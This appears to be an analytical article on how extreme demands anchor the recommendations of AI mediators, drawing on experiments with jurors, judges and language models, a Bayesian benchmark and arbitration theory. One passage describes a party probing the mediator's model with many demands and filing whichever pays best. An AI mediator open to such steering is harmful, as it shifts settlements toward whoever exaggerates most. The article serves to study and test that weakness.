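# Numeric anchors and extreme opening demands in submissions read by AI mediators

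## How a figure in a submission reaches an AI mediator

An AI mediator is a language model that reads both parties' accounts of a dispute and proposes terms on which they might settle. In ordinary mediation, a neutral person helps the parties agree but has no power to bind them. The model does part of that person's work, often including proposing a sum of money, called its recommendation. An AI arbitrator instead drafts a decision. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* does this for construction disputes, and a human arbitrator revises the draft and issues the award. Both kinds of system work from submissions, which are written statements containing the parties' arguments, evidence and figures.

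The parties choose many of the numbers in their submissions. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a number seen just before a numerical judgment tends to pull the judgment towards it, even when the number is irrelevant, an effect they call anchoring. If it affects AI mediators too, a party could raise the recommendation by asking for more. Language models show the effect in simpler tasks. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a robustness failure in which an irrelevant number in the prompt changes how a model ranks competing answers at the moment of prediction. It is harder to say whether the same happens to a model reading a whole case file.

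### A renovation dispute

Suppose a homeowner pays a contractor $240,000 to renovate a house. Within a year, two bathrooms leak and the ground floor starts to lift. The homeowner hires another firm to redo the bathrooms, moves the family to a hotel during the work, and gets a quote for re-laying the floor. The homeowner also commissions a report from a surveyor, who estimates the total cost of repairing the house at $160,000. The homeowner ends the submission with a demand for $500,000. The contractor admits fault, attaches a cheaper quote for the floor from a different firm, and offers $40,000.

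| Figure | What it is | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| $240,000 | Price of the renovation | Evidence figure |
| $48,000 | Invoice for redoing the bathrooms | Evidence figure |
| $7,000 | Hotel receipts | Evidence figure |
| $45,000 | Homeowner's quote for relaying the floor | Evidence figure |
| $15,000 | Contractor's quote for repairing the floor | Evidence figure |
| $160,000 | Surveyor's estimate of the total loss | Evidence figure, with reservations |
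| $500,000 | What the homeowner asks for | Demand figure |
| $40,000 | What the contractor offers | Demand figure |

A demand figure is an amount that a party wants or offers, such as the homeowner's $500,000 or the contractor's $40,000. An evidence figure is a factual claim that bears on the loss. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would make the number false. The $48,000 would be false if the invoice were forged, but nothing could make the $500,000 false because it is only what the homeowner would like. The two quotes for the floor are forecasts and differ by $30,000, but they still count as evidence because a mediator can compare the work each covers and find out why they differ.

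The surveyor's estimate is harder to classify. It is presented as a fact about the house, but the homeowner chose the surveyor, wrote the instructions, and could have withheld the report if the total had been low. The homeowner's other documents add up to $100,000, so the surveyor has found, or assumed, another $60,000 of damage. If the report attributes that $60,000 to rotten joists, for example, and gives moisture readings and a price per metre, a mediator can check each line and the contractor can dispute it. If the report gives only the total, a mediator learns little more from it than from a demand, except that a professional has signed it. It seems best to count the estimate as an evidence figure to the extent that it shows its workings, and to treat a bare total with the same suspicion as a demand. This matters in practice because anyone who removes the demand figures from a submission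 must decide whether to remove the $160,000 too.

In the simplest arrangement, software combines both submissions into a single text, adds an instruction to propose a fair settlement, and passes it all to the model. The model generates its answer piece by piece, and each piece can depend on anything in that text. Evidence and demands arrive in the same form, so only the surrounding words show that the $500,000 is a demand and the $48,000 is a payment. Summarizing the submissions first may not remove the demand's influence, because a summary that says the homeowner seeks $500,000 still gives the model that figure.

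Once a figure is in the mediator's input, it could affect the judgment at several points. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000), a review of research on people, separates retrieving information, integrating it into a judgment, and expressing that judgment on a scale. In the renovation case, a demand for $500,000 might make a reader dwell on the worst of the damage. The reader might also average the demand in as another estimate, or judge the severity of the damage correctly but translate it into too many dollars. For a model, these stages only suggest where to look, but the distinction matters for remedies because correcting the final sum will do little if the demand has already shaped the reading of the evidence.

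### Anchors and extreme demands

The idea of a numeric anchor comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who got a 10 and 45 among those who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

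An anchor is a number that is seen before a numerical judgment and may pull the judgment towards it. The number on the wheel is an irrelevant anchor because it carries no information about the quantity being judged. An informative anchor comes, or seems to come, from a source with some knowledge of the quantity. Chapman and Johnson concentrate on irrelevant anchors because, if people agree that a number is irrelevant and it still moves their judgments, nobody can defend the movement as a sensible use of information. Anchors in mediation are seldom so clearly irrelevant. The homeowner has lived with the leaks and knows the house, so the demand is an informative anchor, however much or little the information is worth. Chapman and Johnson also suggest that subjects may take a number seriously because they assume the experimenter would not have mentioned it without a reason. A model that is told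 to read a submission has better grounds for that assumption than the subjects had.

The demand is among the numbers in the file most likely to act as an anchor. Chapman and Johnson conclude that anchors are strongest when they are on the same scale as the answer and measure the same thing, so that the anchor is itself a possible answer. In one experiment they review, people estimated the height or width of the Brandenburg Gate in metres, and a suggested height shifted estimates of height much more than estimates of width. The $500,000 demand is a possible value for the sum the mediator has to name, whereas the hotel receipts, though also in dollars, measure something else. Incidental numbers, such as a street address or a file reference, are probably less of a worry. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large average effect of about 0.8 standard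 deviations, but a reduced or absent one for incidental numbers.

An extreme demand is a figure far outside the range that the evidence could support. In the renovation case, that range runs from about $70,000 (the bathrooms, the hotel and the contractor's cheaper quote for the floor) to the surveyor's $160,000. A demand for $200,000 would be high, but one for $500,000 is extreme because it is three times the largest estimate of the loss and twice the cost of the whole renovation. Experiments on people suggest that even a figure this implausible can influence a reader. Chapman and Johnson report that when people guessed the year Einstein first visited the United States, the absurd anchors 1215 and 1992 moved their guesses as far as plausible years did. In another experiment, anchors of up to 28 times a lottery's expected value raised the price that people asked for it, though the most extreme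 anchors had a smaller effect in proportion to their size.

To measure how far a demand has moved a recommendation, we need the independent estimate, which is the amount the mediator would recommend from the evidence without seeing any demand figure. Suppose this estimate is $90,000 in the renovation case.

### The anchoring index

The usual measure of the pull comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They took 15 uncertain quantities and first collected estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchors, whose answers play the part of the independent estimate. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs the experiment for AI agents, this group had 53 students. The low and high anchors were the 15th and 85th percentiles of its answers. Another 103 students said whether each quantity lay above or below an anchor and then gave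 their own estimate. The anchoring index compares the movement in the answers with the movement in the anchors:

anchoring index = (median answer under the high anchor − median answer under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors have no effect on the answers, and an index of 1 means the answers move as far as the anchors do. Jacowitz and Kahneman found a mean index of 0.49, according to *Fooling with facts* (2019). The index for the wheel of fortune experiment is 20/55, or 0.36.

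In the renovation dispute, suppose the mediator reads the same two submissions twice, except that the homeowner demands $500,000 in one version and $200,000 in the other. If it recommends $130,000 and $100,000 respectively, the index is 30,000/300,000, or 0.10. (A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so each recommendation should be the median of many runs.) Even at this low index, every extra $1,000 of demand adds $100 to the recommendation, and the homeowner can type a larger number with no extra effort.

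The linear index has a weakness when the sums are far apart. Its denominator grows with the high anchor, so a wild demand can shift the outcome a good deal and still produce an index near zero. Taking logarithms deals with this by comparing proportions instead of dollars:

logarithmic index = ln(answer under the high anchor ÷ answer under the low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

For the renovation, this is ln(1.3)/ln(2.5), or about 0.29. If the pull stayed constant on this scale, doubling the homeowner's demand would raise the recommendation by about 22 percent.

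An experiment with judges shows how much the choice between a linear and a logarithmic index can matter. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) asked trial judges in Ohio to set damages for a man who had lost his right arm. The man mentioned in passing an award he had seen on a court television show, either $150,000 or $10 million. In the plain version of the case, the median awards were $500,000 and $1 million, respectively. The linear index is only 0.05, even though the median award was twice as large with the higher figure. The logarithmic index is 0.17. The effect of the high figure is less certain, because a rank test found no significant difference between judges who heard it and judges who heard no figure. The logarithmic index also allows a $5,000 dispute to be pooled with a $5 million one without the larger dominating the result.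 It can't be calculated when a party offers nothing, because zero has no logarithm.

Neither version uses the independent estimate, but the estimate helps show which way each demand moved the recommendation. If the estimate is $90,000, the $200,000 demand added $10,000 to the recommendation and the $500,000 demand added $40,000. Without the estimate, the same two recommendations could also mean that the $200,000 demand lowered the mediator's figure.

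### Learning, splitting the difference and persuasion

A positive index shows that the demand moved the recommendation. It does not show why, and some of the possible reasons are respectable.

A mediator may learn something from a high demand, because a person who has lived in the house may know of damage that no document records, and the demand could be a sign of it. Rachlinski and colleagues make this point against their own earlier experiments, in which judges who heard a plaintiff's settlement demand shifted their awards towards it. The judges were legally required to ignore the demand, but it was still relevant to what the case was worth. *Fooling with facts* faces the same difficulty, since its anchors usually contained past values of the quantity that people were forecasting. It reports a mean anchoring index of 0.61, above the 0.49 of Jacowitz and Kahneman, and attributes the difference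 partly to the apparent relevance of those numbers. Part of an anchoring index may therefore reflect a reasonable response to the number, and the size of that part depends on how much weight a party's demand deserves.

One way to separate learning from anchoring is to keep the number and change its source. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gives language models the same figures under two descriptions, either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a "reliable reference source", and also asks each question with no figure. Jhang computes a logarithmic index for each description and subtracts one from the other. Movement under the random description cannot be learning, and the extra movement under the reliable description shows how far the model responds to the supposed source. Jhang points out that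 a model may reasonably ignore both figures if it knows the answer, which is possible for the study's factual questions but not for a mediator valuing a botched renovation.

Splitting the difference is a rule that requires no estimate of the loss. A mediator that always took the midpoint would recommend $270,000 when the homeowner demands $500,000 and the contractor offers $40,000, and $120,000 when the homeowner demands $200,000, which gives an index of exactly 0.5. Such a mediator is easy to detect because removing the bathroom invoice from the file doesn't change its recommendation. Milder rules are harder to detect. A mediator that deliberately gave the demand one tenth of the weight and its own $90,000 estimate the rest would recommend $131,000 and $101,000, almost the sums in the example. It might have a reason to do this if it predicted that a homeowner who had asked for $500,000 would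 reject $90,000. Nobody could distinguish this policy from anchoring by looking at the recommendations alone.

Persuasion works through reasons. If the homeowner explains that water has reached the joists and this persuades the mediator to raise its recommendation, the explanation would have had the same effect without a demand. In real disputes, the reasons and the demand arrive together. Rachlinski and colleagues observe that in court records attorneys ask for more when the injuries are worse, so a correlation between demands and awards proves little about the effect of the demand itself. An experiment can separate the two by changing only the digits of the demand and leaving every word of both submissions the same. This rules out persuasion by anything else in the file, but the mediator could still be learning from the demand, because even a $500,000 figure given without reasons comes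 from the homeowner.

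## Theory: how much weight a party's demand deserves

Moving towards a demand is an error only if the mediator moves further than the demand justifies. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising an estimate given new information, provides a standard for how much movement is justified.

### A Bayesian benchmark

Take a dispute simpler than the renovation, with all sums in thousands of dollars. After reading the evidence, but before seeing any demand, the mediator puts the loss at 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The claimant then demands 250. Suppose that claimants in such cases usually ask for 100 more than they lost, and that individuals vary around this habit with a standard deviation of 60, because some are bolder than others or have a poorer idea of their own loss. Then

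demand = true value + usual inflation + noise

The mediator should first subtract the usual inflation, which leaves a corrected demand of 150, and then move part of the way from its own estimate towards that figure. If value and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the right fraction is

weight = var(value) ÷ (var(value) + var(noise)) = 20² ÷ (20² + 60²) = 0.1

and the best estimate is 100 + 0.1 × (150 − 100) = 105. A mediator that forgets to subtract the inflation reaches 100 + 0.1 × (250 − 100) = 115.

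Reading the demand reduces the mediator's typical error (the root mean square) from $20,000 to $19,000 if the mediator corrects for the demand's inflation. Without that correction, the mediator overshoots by an extra $10,000 in every case, and its typical error rises to about $21,400, which is worse than if it had never seen the demand.

The anchoring index cannot detect this mistake. Both mediators have an index of 0.1, the same as in the renovation example, so a mediator with that index could be reasoning perfectly or recommending $10,000 too much for every claimant. To tell them apart, we would have to compare their recommendations over many cases with the true losses, or at least with independent estimates.

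The right weight also depends on how uncertain the mediator is after reading the evidence. If the mediator's own estimate had a standard deviation of 60, the demand would deserve a weight of 0.5. If receipts covered nearly everything and the standard deviation were 5, the weight would fall below 0.01. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found an extreme version of this pattern in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities, about which the model could know nothing. Bose points out that returning the anchor may be rational when the prompt offers no other information. A case file lies between these extremes because it supports an estimate without settling it, and Bose did not test questions of that kind.

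An irrelevant anchor deserves no weight, however unsure the reader is. Low confidence is a good reason to consider a homeowner's figure, which may be informed, but not a random number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* cites earlier work which found that models with low confidence remain susceptible to anchors even when their answers are accurate.

The formula fails for extreme demands. If the claimant asked for 5,000, it would give an estimate of 580, nearly six times what the evidence suggests. This happens because the normal distribution treats an exaggeration of that size as practically impossible, and so attributes part of the high demand to a larger loss. A mediator that allowed for occasional wild exaggeration would conclude that the claimant was exaggerating wildly, and would return to an estimate near 100. An extreme demand therefore deserves less weight than a high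 one, and past some point, the larger the demand, the less it should move the recommendation even in absolute terms.

### Averaging in the midpoint

A mediator might instead treat the demand as one end of a range and lean towards the middle. Armstrong (2004), in *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants*, sets out a model of this that earlier researchers had applied to human arbitrators. The arbitrator averages an independent view of the case with the midpoint of the parties' figures. If *k* is the weight on the midpoint,

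recommendation = (1 − k) × independent estimate + k × (demand + offer) ÷ 2

Suppose the independent estimate is 100, the offer is 50 and *k* is 0.3. A demand of 150 puts the midpoint at 100, so the recommendation is 100. A demand of 400 raises the midpoint to 225 and the recommendation to 137.5. The recommendation rises by 37.5 when the demand rises by 250, so the index is 37.5/250, or 0.15. This is half of *k* because the demand has half the weight in the midpoint.

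Under this rule, both sides gain by exaggerating. Each extra $1,000 demanded adds $150 to the recommendation, and each $1,000 the respondent cuts from the offer subtracts $150. But the respondent reaches a limit first. Against a demand of 400, cutting the offer to nothing only lowers the recommendation to 130. To get it down to 100, the respondent would have to demand 200 from the claimant. A claimant with the same loss who made a modest demand of 110 against the offer of 50 would get 94, which is less than the evidence supports and 43.5 less than the claimant who asked for 400.

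Armstrong proves that if the arbitrator gives the midpoint any fixed positive weight, the parties' figures diverge without limit in equilibrium, that is, when neither side can gain by changing its figure alone. The result holds for any degree of risk aversion, because a higher demand raises the award by the same amount whatever the arbitrator privately thinks of the case, so the claimant takes no extra risk by asking for more. Powers (2015), in *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*, uses the usual term, the "chilling effect", for the tendency of parties who expect a compromise to take extreme positions. Real parties make finite demands, presumably because they fear looking ridiculous or annoying the arbitrator, and the model leaves out these concerns.

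The incentive changes if the mediator gives the midpoint less weight as the figures move apart. Armstrong describes a model of this type too, called equitable settlement. How well it discourages extreme demands depends on how quickly the weight falls. If the weight *k* is 100 ÷ (100 + gap), where the gap is the demand minus the offer, a demand of 400 produces a recommendation of about 128, and larger demands keep raising it towards 150. If *k* is instead the square of that fraction, the recommendation peaks at about 106 when the claimant demands 350 and falls to 104 at a demand of 1,000, so the claimant has a reason to stop at 350.

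Research on human arbitrators is divided on which rule they follow. Bazerman and Farber, in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, found that arbitrators relied more on the facts and less on the offers when the offers were far apart, although parties could still move the award somewhat by changing their offers. *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration* reports that arbitrators tended to split the difference and showed almost no sign of systematically referring to the facts, but it leaves much of the variation in awards unexplained.

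With an AI mediator, a developer can measure the weight directly by changing the two figures and watching the recommendation, instead of inferring it from past awards. Unfortunately, a party with access to the same model can do this too. Armstrong assumes that the parties know the arbitrator's rule, which is a stretch when the arbitrator is human. The assumption is much closer to true for a homeowner who can run the submission through the mediator's model with ten different demands and file the one that pays best.

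### Private knowledge and strategic inflation

A mediator that ignored demands altogether would lose information that the parties have and the documents leave out. The contractor, for instance, may know which of the two quotes for the floor is realistic. A demand may also indicate what a party would refuse, and low demands are especially informative. Since claimants have a strong incentive to ask for too much, a claimant whose documents support 100 but who asks for 70 would very probably settle for 70.

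But the usual inflation depends on how the mediator treats demands. If claimants in the benchmark learn that the mediator subtracts 100, those who exaggerate will all add another 100 to their demands, because doing so carries no penalty and raises the estimate by 10. The mediator eventually notices and subtracts 200 instead, which returns the exaggerators to where they started but hurts honest claimants. Someone who lost 100 and asked for 100 got 90 under the old discount and gets 80 under the new one. Claimants can then inflate their demands again, and the cycle can repeat.

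If everyone inflated their demands by the same amount, the demands would stay as informative as before, because the mediator could subtract that amount. Demands become less informative when parties inflate by different amounts, and they probably will, since some have experienced lawyers and others have never heard of inflating a demand. If the standard deviation of the noise doubled to 120, the right weight on a demand would fall from 0.1 to less than 0.03. Economists call such demands cheap talk, meaning that they are free to make and affect the outcome only through what the listener believes.

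Kong, Silveira and Tang, in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, estimated the size of this loss in wage arbitration between New Jersey local governments and their police and fire unions. Until 1996 the default procedure was final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator has to pick one side's figure, so a party that exaggerates risks losing outright. After that, arbitrators could by default award any sum. Kong and colleagues fitted a model to the earlier cases and used it to simulate what the parties in the later cases would have offered under the old procedure. The expected gap between the two sides' offers more than doubled when the arbitrator was free to compromise. Offers under the old procedure also conveyed information that was more than twice as precise.

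So exaggeration made the offers less informative, as the reply to the objection requires. Yet the free awards came closer to the ideal wage under state law, because being able to choose any figure helped the arbitrators more than the vaguer offers hurt them. The parties were organizations that returned to arbitration repeatedly, and the arbitrators were human professionals whose awards were binding, so the numbers don't carry over to a homeowner and an AI mediator. The study also compares two procedures in which the arbitrator reads the offers, so it doesn't show how an arbitrator who never saw them would have done.

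For the renovation, the objection is weaker than it sounds. If the homeowner suspects rot under the floor, the submission can say so, the contractor can answer, and the mediator can ask for an inspection. The homeowner can also say that having a dry bathroom before winter matters most, which a total of $500,000 doesn't convey. The bare figure can add only what the homeowner knows but cannot or will not put into words. In the benchmark, even perfect use of a demand helped the mediator little. The objection has more force where documents are scarce, as with compensation for pain or a damaged reputation. The mediator's own estimate is very uncertain in those cases, so a demand deserves more weight, but exaggeration is also hardest to detect.

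### Why anchors pull

The benchmark specifies how far a demand should move a mediator, but people move further, and they respond even to numbers from a wheel of fortune. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms to explain this, and each suggests a different test for a language model.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards values that seem plausible, and stop too soon. Rachlinski and colleagues compare this to a car buyer starting from the sticker price, which is usually a good first guess at the final price. The strategy fails when the starting point is arbitrary or the buyer makes too little effort to adjust. A language model could do something similar in its written reasoning by starting with the $500,000 and taking a little off for each weakness in the homeowner's case.

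If insufficient adjustment caused anchoring, more deliberation should weaken it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested this by giving models larger reasoning budgets, and found that no amount of deliberation reduced anchoring. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the anchoring score on all five test questions, but only by 0.015 on average, which fell just short of statistical significance. These results are evidence against insufficient adjustment but don't rule it out, because five questions is a small sample and a model might use its extra reasoning to defend the figure it started from.

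Selective accessibility explains anchoring by what comes to people's minds before they estimate. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, argue that comparing a quantity with an anchor brings certain information to mind, which then stays more accessible when people make their own estimate. According to *Anchoring Revisited*, people tend to test whether the anchor is correct by looking for facts that fit it. Rachlinski and colleagues give the example of students who first considered whether the average textbook cost more or less than $7,163.52. To reject the figure, they would have thought of the most expensive books they knew, and those books were still on their minds when they estimated the average.

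This idea could apply to a language model even if its memory is unlike a student's. It predicts that the demand changes how the model reads the evidence as well as its final sum. Given the same documents and a higher demand, the model should describe worse damage or estimate more hours of repair work.

Scale distortion predicts that the hours will stay the same. In experiments described by Rachlinski and colleagues, Frederick and Mochon asked people to estimate the weight of a giraffe. Those who had first estimated the weight of a raccoon gave lower figures in pounds, but their estimates of the giraffe's height and of how many grand pianos it would balance were no lower. Thinking about the raccoon had changed only how they converted their idea of the giraffe into pounds.

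To separate the two explanations, a tester could ask for the hours of skilled labour in some runs and for dollars in others. If the demand moves only the dollars, scale distortion is the better explanation, and a simple remedy is to have the model estimate hours and materials and ordinary software multiply them by market prices. If the hours move too, the demand has already distorted how the model reads the file, and the multiplication will preserve that distortion. *Anchoring without scale distortion* suggests a second test, which its experiment used on people. The tester inserts several other comparisons on the same scale between the anchor and the final judgment. These should remove any distortion of the scale but leave the information that the anchor brought to mind.

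The remaining explanation is conversational inference, the assumption that a speaker has a reason for mentioning a number. Rachlinski and colleagues set this explanation aside, partly because it overlaps with the others. It deserves more attention for language models, because developers train them to use what a prompt contains. If this explanation is right, the anchoring effect will disappear when the prompt makes clear that the number is random.

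Some models are still influenced by a number described as random. Under Jhang's random-number description, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had an average index of about 0.946. The pull was small in GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but this could be because they recognized that the number was random or because they could already answer many of the questions. Factual knowledge helps less in sentencing. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave an AI decision model called Jev a fixed account of a shoplifting case, preceded by a line reporting the sum of two dice. The average sentence implied by Jev's answers changed with the dice, although Jev had chosen the correct option every time on nine puzzles designed to tempt people into an intuitive wrong answer.

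Relevance alone does not easily explain these results, unless the models assumed that the dice were mentioned for a reason. *Anchoring Revisited* lists another possible explanation, numeric priming, in which a large number makes other large numbers come to mind more easily. The nearest equivalent in a language model would be a tendency to produce numbers like those already in its context, whatever they measure. If models have this tendency, the contractor could lower a recommendation by filling the submission with small figures, such as the price of each tile.

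A party's demand is inherently relevant, so a tester can't honestly describe it to the mediator as random. But the tester could put the same $500,000 figure into the file once as the homeowner's demand and once as a clerical error carried over from another case. A mediator that was only drawing inferences from what the homeowner wants would respond to the figure only when it was presented as the demand.

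## Experiments and court observation: how demands move human negotiators, jurors and judges

For decades, researchers have given negotiators, mock jurors and judges the same dispute with different numbers attached. Jurors and judges resemble an AI mediator more than negotiators do, because they are neutral readers who have to name a figure, although their figure binds the parties and a mediator's does not. Negotiators are themselves parties to the deal.

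An experiment that changes only the demand can show that the demand moves the award, but not how much demands matter in real cases, where money is at stake. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* lists other research methods: archives of verdicts, interviews with jurors after a trial, surveys of judges and attorneys, and observation of real deliberations. These methods capture real decisions, but researchers can't rerun a trial with a different demand to see whether the award changes.

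### First offers in negotiation

Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) studied first offers as anchors. *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) reports that they found sellers who make the first offer get a higher price and buyers who do so pay a lower one. Orr and Guthrie (2006) pooled the experiments on negotiation and found an average correlation of 0.5 between the anchor and the outcome, according to Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*. Differences in the anchor therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in outcomes. Anchors had less effect on professional negotiators and on people who had other numbers to go on, but neither difference was statistically significant.

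This correlation probably overstates how far a neutral reader would move. A buyer who hears a high opening price must consider that the seller may have another customer, and may concede simply to get a deal. Part of the movement therefore comes from bargaining, which a mediator does not do for itself. Bystranowski and colleagues also point out that Orr and Guthrie's method tends to produce larger effects than their own. They found a correlation of 0.38 in the most comparable group of legal experiments.

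### Mock jurors and absurd demands

Mock jurors are a closer match for an AI mediator because they have no stake in the outcome. Chapman and Bornstein (1996) gave students a personal injury case in which the plaintiff's demand ranged from $100 to $1 billion, and asked them to award compensation but no punitive damages. The awards come from the blog post *Why do people always sue for ludicrous amounts of money?* (2012), which quotes the book *Priceless*. The last column of this table gives the logarithmic anchoring index for each increase in the demand.

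| Demand | Award | Award as a share of the demand | Logarithmic index for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $990 | 990% | |
| $20,000 | $36,000 | 180% | 0.68 |
| $5 million | $440,000 | 9% | 0.45 |
| $1 billion | $490,000 | 0.05% | 0.02 |

Every increase in the demand raised the award, but multiplying the demand by 200, from $5 million to $1 billion, raised the award by only 11 percent. The jurors did not punish the plaintiff for wild exaggeration by awarding less at $1 billion than at $5 million. But Bystranowski and colleagues list only 11 to 14 people for each comparison in this study, so the $50,000 difference between the top two awards could easily be due to chance. The twelvefold rise in awards between the $20,000 and $5 million demands is less likely to be due to chance.

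Bystranowski and colleagues report that larger demands in the same study raised awards without changing how severe jurors thought the harm was, as scale distortion predicts. But Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, notes that the demand also influenced how likely jurors thought it was that the defendant had caused the injuries. A distorted sense of dollars can't explain that result, because a probability isn't measured in dollars. If a model behaved like these jurors, asking it for hours of repair work and letting software do the pricing would remove only part of the demand's influence.

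Researchers disagree about whether outrageous demands backfire, according to Bystranowski and colleagues. Many lawyers expect this "boomerang effect", in which the reader decides that the plaintiff is greedy and awards less than a sensible demand would have brought. Some researchers have argued that it exists, but in other studies, including Chapman and Bornstein's, awards rose even when the demands were absurdly high.

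A plaintiff who seems greedy could also lose the case altogether, so we need to know how a high demand affects the chance of winning as well as the size of the award. Campbell, Chao and colleagues (2016) measured both in jury simulations. High demands reduced the plaintiff's credibility somewhat, but they raised awards enough to increase the expected value of the case. According to the table in Bystranowski and colleagues, awards were 1.2 to 1.7 standard deviations higher in the high-demand groups than in the low-demand groups.

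A larger demand can raise the expected value of a claim even if it hurts the plaintiff's credibility and lowers the chance of winning. Suppose plaintiffs who demand $200,000 win 70 percent of the time and collect $100,000 on average when they win, so the claim is worth $70,000. If demanding $500,000 raises the average award to $130,000, the larger demand is still better as long as the chance of winning stays at 54 percent or higher.

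In the renovation dispute, the homeowner doesn't run this risk, because the contractor has already admitted fault. The homeowner could lose credibility only on smaller questions, for instance if the mediator doubts the surveyor's $160,000 estimate because the homeowner demanded $500,000. A tester could check whether an AI mediator does this by asking it how reliable the surveyor's report is when submitted with each demand.

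Campbell, Chao and Robertson returned to the subject in *Time is Money* (2017), a video-based online experiment with 732 people. A large lump-sum demand again raised awards, but a demand of similar size expressed as an amount per day did not.

### Judges and other legal professionals

In an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), legal training did not stop an irrelevant number from influencing judges and prosecutors, who had an average of thirteen years' experience. They read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were told plainly that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence. Those who saw nine months gave longer sentences.

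Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so the researchers had junior lawyers produce it themselves by rolling dice loaded to give a three or a nine. When asked, 79 percent said the demand was not relevant to their sentence, but the sentences still moved towards it. The dice test of the AI decision model Jev closely resembles this experiment. In another version, judges were also influenced when a journalist asked them whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than one year, or than three years. The three experiments had 39 to 52 participants each, and the high and low groups differed by 0.71 to 0.83 standard deviations.

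Imhoff and Nickolaus object that the procedure in these studies was artificial, because no court requires a judge to say whether the prosecutor's demand is too high before passing sentence. In one earlier experiment by Englich, the anchoring effect could disappear when participants skipped that question. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled studies that compared a high anchor with a low one and found a larger effect where participants had first answered a comparative question of this kind (1.06 standard deviations against 0.78), but the difference was not significant. They found no difference in studies with a no-anchor group. Even so, a developer has little to gain by asking a model whether the homeowner's demand is reasonable just before asking it for a recommendation.

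Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) asked judges to set damages and told some of them about a settlement demand, which a mediator would certainly see too. The law required the judges to disregard the demand, but on average they did not. Compared with judges who saw no demand, awards differed by 0.58 standard deviations when the demand was low (100 judges) and 0.86 when it was high (75 judges). Some of this difference could come from judges learning about the case from the demand, but they had a duty to ignore it even if it was informative.

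A legal cap on damages can raise awards, even though it is meant to restrain them and contains no information about what the plaintiff lost. In the later experiments by Rachlinski and colleagues, which involved over 600 trial judges in three countries, judges who learned of a cap awarded more than those who did not. The effect was 0.46 standard deviations among Canadian judges and 0.95 among American ones.

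Across the legal experiments that Bystranowski and colleagues pooled, anchors moved professionals slightly less than laypeople. In studies with a no-anchor group, the effect was 0.49 standard deviations for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople. In studies comparing a high anchor with a low one, it was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for laypeople. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the professional group included 244 law students, so the comparison may understate how much experience as a judge can reduce anchoring. In Englich's comparison, however, anchors moved junior lawyers and experienced judges equally far, though the judges felt more certain of their sentences.

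Judges may be susceptible to demands partly because the evidence leaves so much open to judgment. When experienced judges read the full file of the rape case, their decisions ranged from acquittal to five and a half years in prison. An AI mediator could be in a similar position if it has read every invoice and still can't tell whether the joists are rotten.

### When the other side names a figure too

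Each of these experiments gave the reader one main number, but a mediator almost always gets two. The contractor's $40,000 may pull the recommendation down while the homeowner's $500,000 pulls it up.

Imhoff and Nickolaus tested this with 475 German law students, who read a case file about a man who had killed another man in a bar by hitting him over the head with a bottle. The file contained a police report, a doctor's report, witness statements and both sides' speeches. The students set a prison sentence without first having to compare it with either demand. The researchers varied both demands and their order. The table gives the average sentences in months.

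| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Midpoint | Sentence when prosecution came first | Sentence when defence came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 90 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 114 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 90 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Raising the prosecution's demand by 48 months added 13 or 15 months to the sentence, depending on the order (an anchoring index of about 0.3). Lowering the defence's demand by the same amount took off 17 or 18 months (an index of roughly 0.36). The defence could therefore fully offset a harsher prosecution demand by asking for less. If the students were averaging their own view of the case with the midpoint of the two demands, as in Armstrong's model of arbitrators, they gave the midpoint about two thirds of the weight. That is a lot for readers with a full case file, although Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that a judge may reasonably treat both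 demands as the opinions of legal experts.

The order of the demands made no difference, although Englich and others had argued that defendants suffer when the prosecutor speaks first. The students could turn back to the earlier page, but real judges can likewise consult their notes, and a language model has the whole text. Englich also reports that defence lawyers unknowingly move their own recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand. The experiment could not test this part of the argument because Imhoff and Nickolaus wrote the defence's figures themselves. In the renovation dispute, a contractor who reads the demand for $500,000 before replying might offer $60,000 instead of $40,000, so the homeowner would have influenced both figures the mediator receives.

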